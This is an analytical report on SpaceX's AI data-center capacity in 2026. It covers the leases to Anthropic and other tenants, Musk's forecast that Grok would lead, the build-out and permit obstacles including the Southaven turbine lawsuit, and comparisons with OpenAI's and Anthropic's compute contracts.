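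If all $2.2 billion was rent at Google's price, it paid for an average of 89,000 GPUs over the quarter. If deliveries rose steadily from zero, the number would have reached about 178,000 by the end of the quarter, or 0.36 GW, leaving 0.79 GW for SpaceX. Some of the money must have come from Cursor and Grok, so SpaceX probably kept more than that, unless the new tenants were paying reduced fees. A reasonable range is 0.8 to 1.1 GW, or roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

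The assumption about power per chip makes less difference than the delivery dates. If each GPU at Colossus 2 takes 1.6 kilowatts, SpaceX could have had between 0.67 and 1.20 GW, rather than between 0.49 and 1.15 GW. At 2.4 kilowatts, the range is 0.31 to 1.10 GW.

Robonomics made a similar estimate in June, before the reported expansion. It added Google's 110,000 GPUs to Anthropic's 95,000 and concluded that tenants held around 40 percent of Colossus 2. That would have left SpaceX 345,000 GPUs there, about 0.7 GW.

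At the end of March, before any of these leases began, SpaceX had 1.0 GW of computing capacity. By late September it had added 0.7 GW and leased about as much to tenants, so Grok had roughly the same compute available as six months earlier. That was still at least twice what the whole company had in mid-2025, and nearly all the chips SpaceX kept were of the newest types. But six months without growth left SpaceX poorly prepared for the acceleration that Musk's forecast required.

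### Why SpaceX rented to a rival

SpaceX said it meant to overtake Anthropic while leasing it about 0.5 GW of compute under the original contract alone. Any shortage of compute at SpaceXAI was partly its own choice, which it could have started to reverse in August.

The leases set Grok back only to a limited extent. Under the scaling laws, working with 0.8 to 1.1 GW instead of 1.7 GW means a loss equal to between a fifth and a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The leases also strengthened Anthropic, which might have rented the same chips elsewhere, but perhaps not quickly. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said in October, "There are many customers asking for compute."

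The simplest argument for renting is that SpaceX had chips it was not using. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* says that the Anthropic contract made money from "dormant capacity". That is plausible for Colossus 1, which had three types of chip. Fast chips have to wait for slow ones in a large training run, so the mixture is awkward to use for a single job. Wccftech gives this "mish mash" as the reason SpaceX rented the site out. SpaceX's AI lab had also lost the last of its founding researchers in March, and may not have had enough good experiments to use all its chips.

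In June SpaceX also told investors in its prospectus that it had "sufficient" capacity for its own training and inference as well as for its tenants. The claim deserves some weight because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, but "sufficient" is vague.

The leases at Colossus 2 are harder to explain by idle chips. Those GPUs were SpaceX's newest, and they were at the site where it was training Grok 5. SpaceX more likely rented them out because it valued the money more than the extra research. Musk's later instruction to judge the AI business by revenue per GPU reflects the same preference.

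Anthropic's original rent comes to $15 billion a year, almost as much as SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses together earned in 2025. The leases helped cut the AI segment's operating loss from $2.5 billion in the first quarter to $1.3 billion in the second. In the third quarter the whole company made an operating profit of $2.8 billion.

SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI equipment in 2025, equal to ten months of Anthropic's rent. Morningstar's estimate that the rent would pay back SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month is too optimistic. Morningstar used the construction cost per megawatt from a draft of the prospectus, and its estimate can't include the chips.

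A rougher but safer calculation uses SpaceX's total spending on AI equipment, which was $33 billion in the four quarters to June 2026. The company added 1.0 GW of capacity in that time. Anthropic's original lease brings in about $29 billion per gigawatt each year, so it would pay back the equipment in about 13 months, and Google's would do so in about eight. The true times could be shorter, because some of the $33 billion paid for unfinished capacity, or longer, because the calculation leaves out electricity, staff and interest.

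Even 13 months is a very fast payback for a data center. On the August earnings call, Johnsen described capital as "becoming almost an item that you would put otherwise in COGS", the direct cost of what a company sells. Bavto (2026), writing for the data center directory Baxtel, objected that SpaceX never defined which costs it was counting. A payback period based on GPUs alone is much shorter than one that includes power equipment, cooling, land and financing.

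Any such payback also depends on the tenants staying. If all three paid full rent to the end of their terms, their leases would be worth about $80 billion, excluding Anthropic's expansion. SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from its compute agreements in the second quarter, because it counts only the period in which neither side can cancel. If that sum covers all three tenants, less than a fifth of the $80 billion was protected from cancellation. Anthropic can leave if it finds something cheaper, with the same short notice that would let SpaceX take chips back for Grok.

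Morningstar was unconvinced by the strategy. Its *SpaceX Earnings* (2026) valued the shares at $62, less than half the expected listing price of $135, and identified the AI business as the largest source of uncertainty in the company's value. It described that business as based on deploying computing power rapidly and renting it out.

A need for cash explains the timing of the Anthropic deal better than it explains the later expansion. SpaceX had $24.7 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and was about to seek far more from public investors when it signed the deal in May. The contract, worth $15 billion a year, made the AI segment easier to sell to those investors. By the end of June, after the share sale and a $25 billion bond issue, SpaceX held $100 billion in cash and securities. That would have covered more than a year of capital spending at the second-quarter rate, so SpaceX could have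 afforded to keep the next batch of chips for itself.

### Training, inference and unused chips

SpaceX's filings don't reveal how it divided its remaining compute between training new models and answering users.

OpenAI's usage gives a rough guide to how much power SpaceX needed for inference. Half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, spread over around a billion users, is about one watt per user. At the same rate, Grok's 117 million monthly users would need a little over 0.1 GW. That would have left most of SpaceX's 0.8 to 1.1 GW for research. Cursor's customers make the estimate less certain, because a coding agent that works for hours uses far more compute than a chatbot answering a question.

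Between the first and second quarters, SpaceX's nameplate capacity grew by 40 percent, but research and development costs in its AI segment fell from $2.4 billion to $2.2 billion. The segment's direct cost of sales more than doubled, from $456 million to $1.1 billion. One would expect this pattern if chips moved from research to paying tenants, because their depreciation and electricity would move from research costs to cost of sales. Research costs also include salaries and stock awards, so research compute could have fallen by more or less than the 8 percent fall in those costs.

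The accounts also don't distinguish busy chips from idle ones. A GPU depreciates on the books at the same rate whether it is training Grok 5 or waiting for an engineer to fix a failed run. Musk's threats over wasted GPUs suggest that some of SpaceX's were idle. If so, SpaceX used less compute for research than one would estimate by subtracting other uses from its nameplate capacity.

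## What SpaceX planned to add

SpaceX kept roughly 0.8 to 1.1 GW for its own AI work in late September, so Musk's forecast depended partly on how much more it could switch on in the following months. Its only public plan to add much capacity before late March 2027 was to pass 2 GW by the end of 2026. SpaceX had already promised its tenants about as much capacity as that plan would add.

### The targets and the six months

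Musk and Johnsen set the main targets on the earnings call of 4 August. In the edited transcript from SpaceX (2026), both expect to end 2026 with over 2 GW, and Musk says the total a year later may be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts". Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported this as "up to 10 gigawatts", but Musk's wording literally means only that the total may be above 7.5 GW.

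Later in the call, according to machine captions from SpaceX (2026), Musk gave a separate target of 20 GW for power and cooling by the end of 2027. He expected to reach about 15 GW, since perhaps a quarter of the projects would run late. An analyst mentioned Terafab, SpaceX's planned chip plant, but Johnsen's answer didn't address it. Before the call, on 9 June, James (2026), in *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, described AI1, a planned satellite with a 120-kilowatt computing payload.

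| Plan | Source and date | Due | Training compute by late March 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 GW of compute | SpaceX, 4 August | End of 2026 | Yes, but tenants have a claim on it |
| Closer to 10 GW than 5 | SpaceX, 4 August | End of 2027 | Only what arrives in the first weeks of 2027 |
| 20 GW of power and cooling | SpaceX, 4 August | End of 2027 | Only if chips are waiting for power |
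| AI1 satellites | James, 9 June | First launches in 2027 | No |
| Terafab | SpaceX, 4 August | No date given | No |

Chips that arrive in March would do little for a model that has to lead that month. If the final pretraining run takes 90 days, and post-training and testing take another 30, the chips used to train a model that leads on 24 March must be working by 24 November. Musk's earlier forecast was to match Fable or GPT-6 between 24 November and 24 December. On the same schedule, the chips for that model had to be working between late July and late August, before he made the forecast. Chips that arrive later could still be used for experiments, post-training and answering users' questions, which would free older chips for training.

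Once SpaceX has delivered all the leased capacity, including Anthropic's expansion in December, its tenants hold about 1.2 GW. If SpaceX reaches only 2 GW in total, it keeps 0.8 GW, the bottom of its September range. Under the plan in place when Musk made his forecast, Grok could have ended the year with no more compute than it had in September.

Johnsen also announced in August that SpaceX had contracted another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue over six months, starting in October. Musk's forecast covers almost exactly the same six months. At Google's price per chip, $6.7 billion would pay for an average of about 134,000 GPUs, or 0.27 GW, over that period. Some or all of this capacity may be the Anthropic expansion, in which case the 1.2 GW already includes it.

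The outlook improved after the forecast. On the October earnings call, Musk said he expected to install about 200,000 GB300 chips a month for the rest of the year and finish it with 2.5 to 3 GW, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He also said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 GW at the end of 2027. After subtracting the leased capacity, SpaceX would have 1.3 to 1.8 GW at the end of this year, perhaps 60 percent more than it had in September. Under the scaling laws, a 60 percent increase would give about a fifth of the gain from a tenfold increase.

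Musk also announced a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units, Nvidia's next generation, by the end of June 2027. He thought it would greatly help Grok become possibly the best model, or at least a very competitive one. But he had said SpaceX would be in the lead by March, three months earlier, and a 90-day training run started when the cluster was finished would end in late September. Either he expected to lead before his best training hardware was ready, or the March date had already started to slip.

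Musk expected only about 10 percent of SpaceX's compute to go to training Grok in the long run, with the rest running models or serving outside customers, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. A tenth of 10 GW is 1 GW, about what SpaceX had for all its own AI work in September. At 2 to 3 kilowatts per unit, the June cluster would need 0.9 to 1.3 GW, or 7 to 10 percent of 13 GW, which is consistent with that share.

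### From a site to a working cluster

Builders start with a site, which means land, a building and fiber lines. xAI saved months at Colossus 1 by moving into an old factory. A new building can delay the whole project if the ground needs work or the local authority refuses permission.

Getting power usually takes longest. A utility has to study whether its grid can carry the load, then build a substation and sometimes new lines or power plants. A company in a hurry can run its own gas turbines in the meantime, but turbine makers have long backlogs and a large gas plant normally needs an air permit. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's analysis of the October targets, reports that SpaceX has started casting its own turbine blades.

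SpaceX decided in August to build only on Nvidia chips, so it has no second supplier if Nvidia delivers late. The Decoder reported that the August target could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs. Musk said he understood that SpaceX would get "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the October targets would require purchases equal to 29 to 58 percent of Nvidia's current annual revenue rate, while Nvidia's largest direct customer accounts for 16 percent. Nvidia would have to grow very fast or sell less to other buyers.

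The supply of memory chips could limit Nvidia's growth. In August Musk called them the limiting factor and said that output was rising by about 20 percent a year while demand rose by 200 percent or more. He was explaining why rents would stay high, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. His point also applies to SpaceX as a buyer, because Nvidia's AI chips can't work without memory.

More chips need more cooling, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. SpaceX's nameplate figures exclude cooling, because the definition in its second-quarter filing, which Cape Fear Advisors quote, counts only the power draw of the installed GPUs. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.25, 10 GW of nameplate compute needs 12.5 GW of electricity. If Musk's expected 15 GW of power and cooling means total electricity, the margin is 2.5 GW, not 5. At the same ratio, SpaceX would need more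 than 16 GW for the October target of 13 GW.

Chips need a network to train a model together. In a large training run, they must exchange results many times a minute over thousands of cables and optical links, and one bad link can delay all of them. SpaceX can count a GPU as nameplate compute once it is installed, even if the network around it isn't ready.

The last step is testing, which finds faulty chips, loose cables and leaking coolant before they ruin a run. Some faults only appear later. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 loses about 55 a day, and one of 440,000 loses about 240. Engineers therefore save the state of a run often, so that they can restart it without losing much work. If they do this badly, the cluster may spend much of its time recovering.

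Musk said in October that power, cooling and infrastructure were now a tighter limit than chips. SpaceX's numbers from late spring support this, at least at Colossus 2, which seems to have had more GPUs than it could power in early June. Musk planned to avoid the problem by building more power and cooling than his chips needed. That makes sense because the chips cost far more than the equipment around them and earn nothing until they have power.

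### The turbines in Southaven

Colossus 2 draws power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, and SpaceX is defending them in court. The civil rights organization NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged annual emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

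The dispute is partly about time. The Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete permit application for a major new source of pollution, while SpaceX got its first chips running at Colossus 2 in 91 days. The company argued, among other things, that the turbines were "mobile sources", a category that mainly covers vehicles and other engines that move around. If the court had agreed, the ordinary permit rules for power plants would not have applied and SpaceX could have skipped the wait.

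Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on 30 October, according to press reports summarized in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan, that the NAACP had the right to sue, and that the law allowing private groups to bring such cases was constitutional. She did not decide whether the company had broken the Clean Air Act. The company had also tried to pause the case by telling an appeals court that the US military relied on Grok for targeting.

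The Trump administration sided with the company. It asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The judge refused, Hotty Toddy News Services reported on 21 October (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, calls such suits an essential backstop, and often a last resort, for communities when regulators fail to hold polluters to account (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

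The NAACP wants the court to stop the plant from operating, which could leave SpaceX with chips it had paid for and couldn't run. A shutdown is unlikely before late March 2027 because the case has only just survived the motion to dismiss, though a judge can order an earlier halt. The suit is a bigger threat to the plans for the end of 2027. A company that wants 15 GW of power in a little over a year can't easily wait for every permit, and after the October ruling it would be risky to start new turbines in Mississippi without one. When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Musk in August about permits, chips and turbines, Musk discussed power equipment and chips but not permits.

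### How fast SpaceX had built so far

The 122 days at Colossus 1 and the 91 days at Colossus 2 measure only the time to a first group of chips. Filling a site takes much longer. In October Musk said he was often spending four days a week in Memphis, working day and night, to get Colossus 2 running. The growth in SpaceX's total capacity is therefore a better guide to its plans than these build times.

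| Period or target | Capacity at the end | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 0.6 GW | 0.07 GW |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.07 GW |
| April to June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 0.13 GW |
| July to September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 0.10 GW |
| August target for the end of 2026 | 2.0 GW | 0.10 GW |
| October target for the end of 2026 | 2.5 to 3 GW | 0.27 to 0.43 GW |
| August target for the end of 2027, from 2 GW | 7.5 to 10 GW | 0.46 to 0.67 GW |
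| October target for the end of 2027, from 3 GW | 13 GW | 0.83 GW |

To meet the August target for 2026, SpaceX only had to keep up its summer pace. It seems to have gone faster. Johnsen said on 20 October that capacity would reach nearly 2 GW or 2.2 GW by the end of the month. Cape Fear Advisors found both figures in published transcripts and think the lower one fits the chip deliveries better. Even the lower figure means SpaceX was adding as much in one month as it had in the whole summer.

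The October target for 2026 is consistent with the chip deliveries Musk described. Three months of deliveries at 200,000 GB300s a month would add 600,000 chips. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each, they would raise SpaceX's capacity from 1.7 GW to between 2.5 and 2.9 GW. SpaceX also raised its planned spending to match, to between $35 billion and $40 billion for the fourth quarter. In August, Johnsen had expected spending to stay near the second quarter's level, around $18 billion a quarter, for the rest of the year.

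At the same pace of 200,000 chips a month, SpaceX would add 2.4 million chips in 2027. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 4.8 GW, less than half of the 10 GW Musk was confident of adding. To reach 10 GW, SpaceX would have to roughly double its monthly pace, use new Rubin units that draw over 4 kilowatts each, or combine a smaller increase in both. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost at no less than $225 billion in 2027. That is more than twice the cash and securities SpaceX held in June, so the company would need a great deal of new borrowing or rent.

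SpaceX's earlier claims about its hardware have a mixed record. It described Colossus 2 as gigawatt-scale before the site had reached that size, but it was on course to beat its August target for total capacity, which mattered most for Musk's six-month timeline. That target was modest, and Musk set it less than five months before the deadline. To meet the goals for the end of 2027, capacity would have to grow several times as fast as in the best quarter SpaceX had reported by September.

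### Terafab and data centers in orbit

Terafab would let SpaceX make its own chips and depend less on Nvidia. In October SpaceX projected volume production in 2028, which Cape Fear Advisors interpreted as around the third quarter. That is about a year and a half after Musk expected SpaceX to lead. Until then, SpaceX's August decision to build only on Nvidia hardware leaves little room for its own chips.

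SpaceX also planned to put data centers in orbit later in the decade. Musk made the case for them in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his main points. A satellite in a suitable orbit gets almost continuous sunlight. Musk said solar panels there were five times as effective as on the ground, and cost less because they need no heavy glass or protection from the weather. A data center in orbit also needs no land or grid connection, and Musk argued that the builders of the grid could not add power plants fast enough for AI. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months (by February 2029), and probably closer to 30 (August 2028).

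Cost is a weaker argument for orbit than speed. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a 2-kilowatt GPU costs 20 cents an hour, and Google was paying SpaceX about $11.46 an hour for each GPU. Free sunlight therefore saves little, while a launch adds a cost that a data center in Memphis avoids. Orbit makes more sense if companies on the ground can't get power or permits at any reasonable price, which is roughly what happened in Southaven.

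Engineers would also have to protect the chips from radiation and send huge amounts of data back to Earth. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it must radiate it, though Musk considers cooling less of a problem in space. A flat radiator at 60 degrees Celsius, facing empty space on both sides, would need an area of about 100 square meters to get rid of 120 kilowatts of heat. Chips in a large cluster fail every day, and repairs in space would be difficult. Deutsche Bank judged that the obstacles had more to do with engineering than with physics.

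SpaceX would need more than 8,300 satellites of 120 kilowatts each to reach 1 GW. In June it had about 10,200 satellites of all kinds in orbit. In August Musk described the Starmind satellite, which appears to be a later version of AI1 or a new name for it. It would carry an adapted Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs, and he expected the first launches in 2027.

All of this depends on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, whose schedule had already slipped. In August, Musk expected the fourteenth flight by the end of the month and, a year later, at least one flight a day. The fourteenth flight took place in the last week of September, and in October he predicted two launches a week for the second half of 2027. At that rate, each Starship would have to carry 80 of the satellites to put 1 GW into orbit in a year.

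## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about their compute

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much compute it had running in September 2026, when Musk predicted that SpaceX would overtake them. Figures exist for 2025, but since then both labs have mostly announced capacity that will arrive over several years. Anthropic has disclosed more because it filed a prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. OpenAI will probably not go public until 2027, according to *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026), so outsiders know its contracts mainly from announcements, leaks and its suppliers.

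### Capacity in operation

OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 GW of data center capacity in 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. Blockport puts Anthropic at 1.4 GW for the same year. Both figures are now out of date, and OpenAI has updated its own only with projections of a total in the low double digits of gigawatts within 12 months and 30 GW by 2030. The document probably dates from about April 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue reached the $30 billion Blockport mentions. If so, the 12-month projection is for April 2027, a few weeks after Musk expected SpaceX to be in the lead.

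If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year, it would have reached about 4.2 GW by 24 September 2026 and about 8 GW by the end of April 2027. The second number is somewhat below OpenAI's target, so the company was counting on growing faster than before. It was also writing for investors and presenting its computing power to them as an advantage over Anthropic.

Dividing Anthropic's compute spending by the price per gigawatt gives a rough estimate of its capacity. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You.

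OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, allow an estimate of what it paid for compute. OpenAI had $34 billion in costs that year and paid close to half of it to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW over the year, so it paid Microsoft almost $14 billion per gigawatt. Some of that money was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, so the compute itself probably cost between $10 billion and $14 billion per gigawatt.

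- Anthropic's original SpaceX lease cost $3.75 billion in the quarter and covered about 0.5 GW.
- That leaves up to $6.25 billion for all other suppliers, or $25 billion a year, which would pay for 1.8 to 2.5 GW.
- The total is 2.3 to 3.0 GW.

If Anthropic was already paying for part of its expanded SpaceX lease, the total falls to about 2 GW, because SpaceX charges much more per gigawatt. Amazon's and Google's own chips may cost less than the Nvidia chips OpenAI rented from Microsoft, which would raise the total. The published accounts don't allow an estimate more precise than 2 to 3 GW.

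### What OpenAI had under contract

OpenAI made its best-known agreements in 2025. The table gives the sizes the companies announced, so the 2025 rows do not show how much capacity was running in September 2026.

| Agreement | Announced | Size | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, for Stargate sites | July 2025 | 4.5 GW | In stages, to late 2028 in New Mexico |
| Nvidia chips | September 2025 | At least 10 GW, then 5 GW (February 2026) | First gigawatt in the second half of 2026 |
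| AMD chips | October 2025 | 6 GW | First gigawatt in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom chips | October 2025 | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 to the end of 2029 |
| Microsoft cloud | October 2025 | $250 billion of services | Over several years |
| Camellia site | July 2026 | 3.2 GW | Planned |
| SB Energy campus | August 2026 | 10 GW | Planned |

Stargate is OpenAI's name for the data centers that partners build for it. The first, in Abilene, Texas, began running in September 2025 on chips that Oracle owns. Oracle also owns the chips at a site in New Mexico that was still under construction a year later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch expects that site alone to have three times as much computing power at the end of 2028 as all of OpenAI's sites had at the end of 2025.

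At Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Texas, the power supply lagged behind construction. The state had permitted 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. On 19 November 2026 it permitted 2,582 MW, Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter. Texas had just ended a two-month pause on such permits, and its governor-elect had said during her campaign that she would pause them again until the state had new safeguards. OpenAI's builders depended on gas permits, as SpaceX did in Mississippi.

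The newest announcements are the furthest from producing compute. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a lease for one campus more than five times the size of OpenAI's whole 2025 fleet. *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026) puts the cost of the 3.2 GW Camellia project at $20 billion, or about $6 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX spent around $33 billion per gigawatt added, so the Camellia price is very unlikely to include the chips.

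The three chip agreements originally totaled 26 GW. Adding this to the capacity of the sites would count the same capacity twice, because OpenAI announced chips and data centers separately, and a gigawatt of AMD chips needs a gigawatt of data center. All three suppliers planned their first deliveries for the second half of 2026, so these chips can have made up only a small part of the compute OpenAI was using in September.

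Some of the agreements were also conditional. In a letter of intent, not a final contract, Nvidia offered to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as its chips went into service. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead, and OpenAI announced 5 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares cheaply, but that right takes effect in stages as OpenAI buys chips and AMD's share price rises.

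In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By September 2026, Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* gave a figure of $750 billion. The two totals probably cover different sets of agreements, since a list of contracts would leave out the letters of intent that a list of ambitions would include. Even the smaller total is about 40 times what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025.

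### What Anthropic had under contract

Anthropic rents from more suppliers than OpenAI did in its early years, and these suppliers use different chips. In May 2026, GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an Anthropic investor, published a statement in which Anthropic listed up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon and 5 GW of TPUs (Google's AI chips) from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic called AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider and training partner.

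| Supplier | Capacity | Money | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | At least $110.0 billion | Over ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | At least $121.3 billion to Google | About 3.5 GW from 2027 to 2031 |
| Microsoft | Up to 1 GW (2025 figure) | At least $44.9 billion | As Microsoft completes it |
| SpaceX | About 0.95 GW with the expansion | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 |
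| Anthropic Direct (leased chips) | – | $125.2 billion in rent | First site opened in 2026 |

The minimums for the three big cloud companies come from an amended prospectus, summarized in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver. Two of the sums had grown within weeks. Parekh's *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill*, based on a draft of the same prospectus, gives $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. The Microsoft contract was worth $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025.

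Amazon's Trainium chips were the largest part of Anthropic's existing supply. In October 2025, Amazon said that its Project Rainier cluster had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic would be using more than a million by the end of that year. When the two companies announced the 5 GW agreement in April 2026, they expected nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026.

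Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon covers far less than the headline 5 GW of capacity. Spread over ten years, $110 billion is $11 billion a year, which pays for about 1 GW on average at $10 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt a year. Trainium may be cheap enough to double this, but most of the 5 GW would still be an option that Anthropic has yet to take up.

The size of the Google agreement is unclear. Anthropic's statement gives 5 GW, while inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* gives about 3.5 GW, which Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031. The smaller number may leave out chips that Google supplies by another route. The agreement covers next-generation TPUs, and those due from 2027 could not have helped train the models that Musk wanted to match. In September 2026 Anthropic was still using TPUs rented under earlier agreements. The largest of these, from October 2025, promised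 well over a gigawatt during 2026.

SpaceX became one of Anthropic's biggest suppliers within five months. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists deals with SpaceX from May to October 2026 worth up to $120.5 billion. That is close to the $112 billion that the reported expansion would cost over three years at $3.1 billion a month. The original SpaceX lease accounted for over a third of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, and SpaceX accounted for around half of the increase in that bill since the second quarter.

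Reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $517 billion to about $800 billion, partly because they count different things. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) separates four amounts in the first public prospectus.

- Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments on 30 June 2026.
- It had signed another $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.
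- It added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after that date.
- It expected to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU compute from 2028 to 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of commitments.

These categories overlap, so adding them up would count some commitments twice. Anthropic left the overall total blank in the prospectus. Forlini dates $417 billion of the commitments to 31 December 2025, but Global Data Center Hub gives only $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun for that date. The lower figures are more plausible because Anthropic signed its largest deals with Amazon, Google and SpaceX in 2026.

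### Renting and owning

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while SpaceX spent $23.6 billion on AI equipment. Both paid for the same kind of machines, but Anthropic mostly rented them from suppliers, which handled the construction and most of the borrowing. OpenAI also rents most of its compute.

A cloud contract gets a lab chips quickly only if the supplier has some to spare. Otherwise the lab has to wait for a new building. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so it had to order its September 2026 capacity between March and September 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by July 2026. No sensible buyer would have ordered enough chips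 in advance to support that much growth.

SpaceX could build faster than this because it controlled the site, the power plant and the installation crews. It also had chips ready when Anthropic needed them. Anthropic's original lease costs about $29 billion per gigawatt each year, at least twice the rate OpenAI seems to have paid Microsoft in 2025. The difference is partly because newer chips do more work per watt, and probably also because Anthropic paid extra to get hundreds of thousands of GPUs within weeks.

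Owning chips is cheaper than renting them in the long run if they stay in use. At SpaceX's cost of $33 billion per gigawatt, the equipment costs $6.6 billion a year over five years. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, including cooling, adds about $1.1 billion a year. Even with staff and interest, the total would probably be less than the $10 billion to $14 billion a lab pays to rent. But the owner has to raise the $33 billion up front and loses money on any chip that sits idle or becomes outdated early.

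Broadcom agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent by buying notes from Anthropic at 9 percent interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so if Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

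Renting compute also leaves Anthropic with fixed bills while its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) emphasizes this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has agreed to 20-year terms for certain power and data center arrangements, in which it bears the fuel costs without a cap. Its Broadcom chip leases run for five years, so it could go through four generations of chips before such a power contract ends. Anthropic has money to meet its obligations for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand, and the company planned to raise another $56 billion to $63 billion by selling shares, based on the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

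A company that rents its computing power has less control over its hardware. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and had to write software to assign work among them. It told investors that this took years and a lot of money, but it can now shift work when one supplier is late or expensive. SpaceX only has to write software for Nvidia's hardware and can arrange a whole site around a single training run, but it has no other supplier's chips to shift work to.

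Most of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, and could learn enough about its business from how it uses their services to compete better against it. All three have invested in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep it supplied.

The SpaceX lease is riskier because SpaceX says it wants to overtake Anthropic, and it can end the original contract on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would then have to find other chips quickly. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, not counting the expansion that made the lease much bigger. Anthropic has $131 billion and could afford that, but it may not be able to find enough chips at any price.

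Since 2026 Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to owning its compute. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in buildings that partners run only for it. It reserves the buildings first and chooses the chips later, so it can use the best ones available when a building is ready. The first such site opened in 2026, but Anthropic signed most of the leases from around the end of September onward, too late to affect Musk's comparison.

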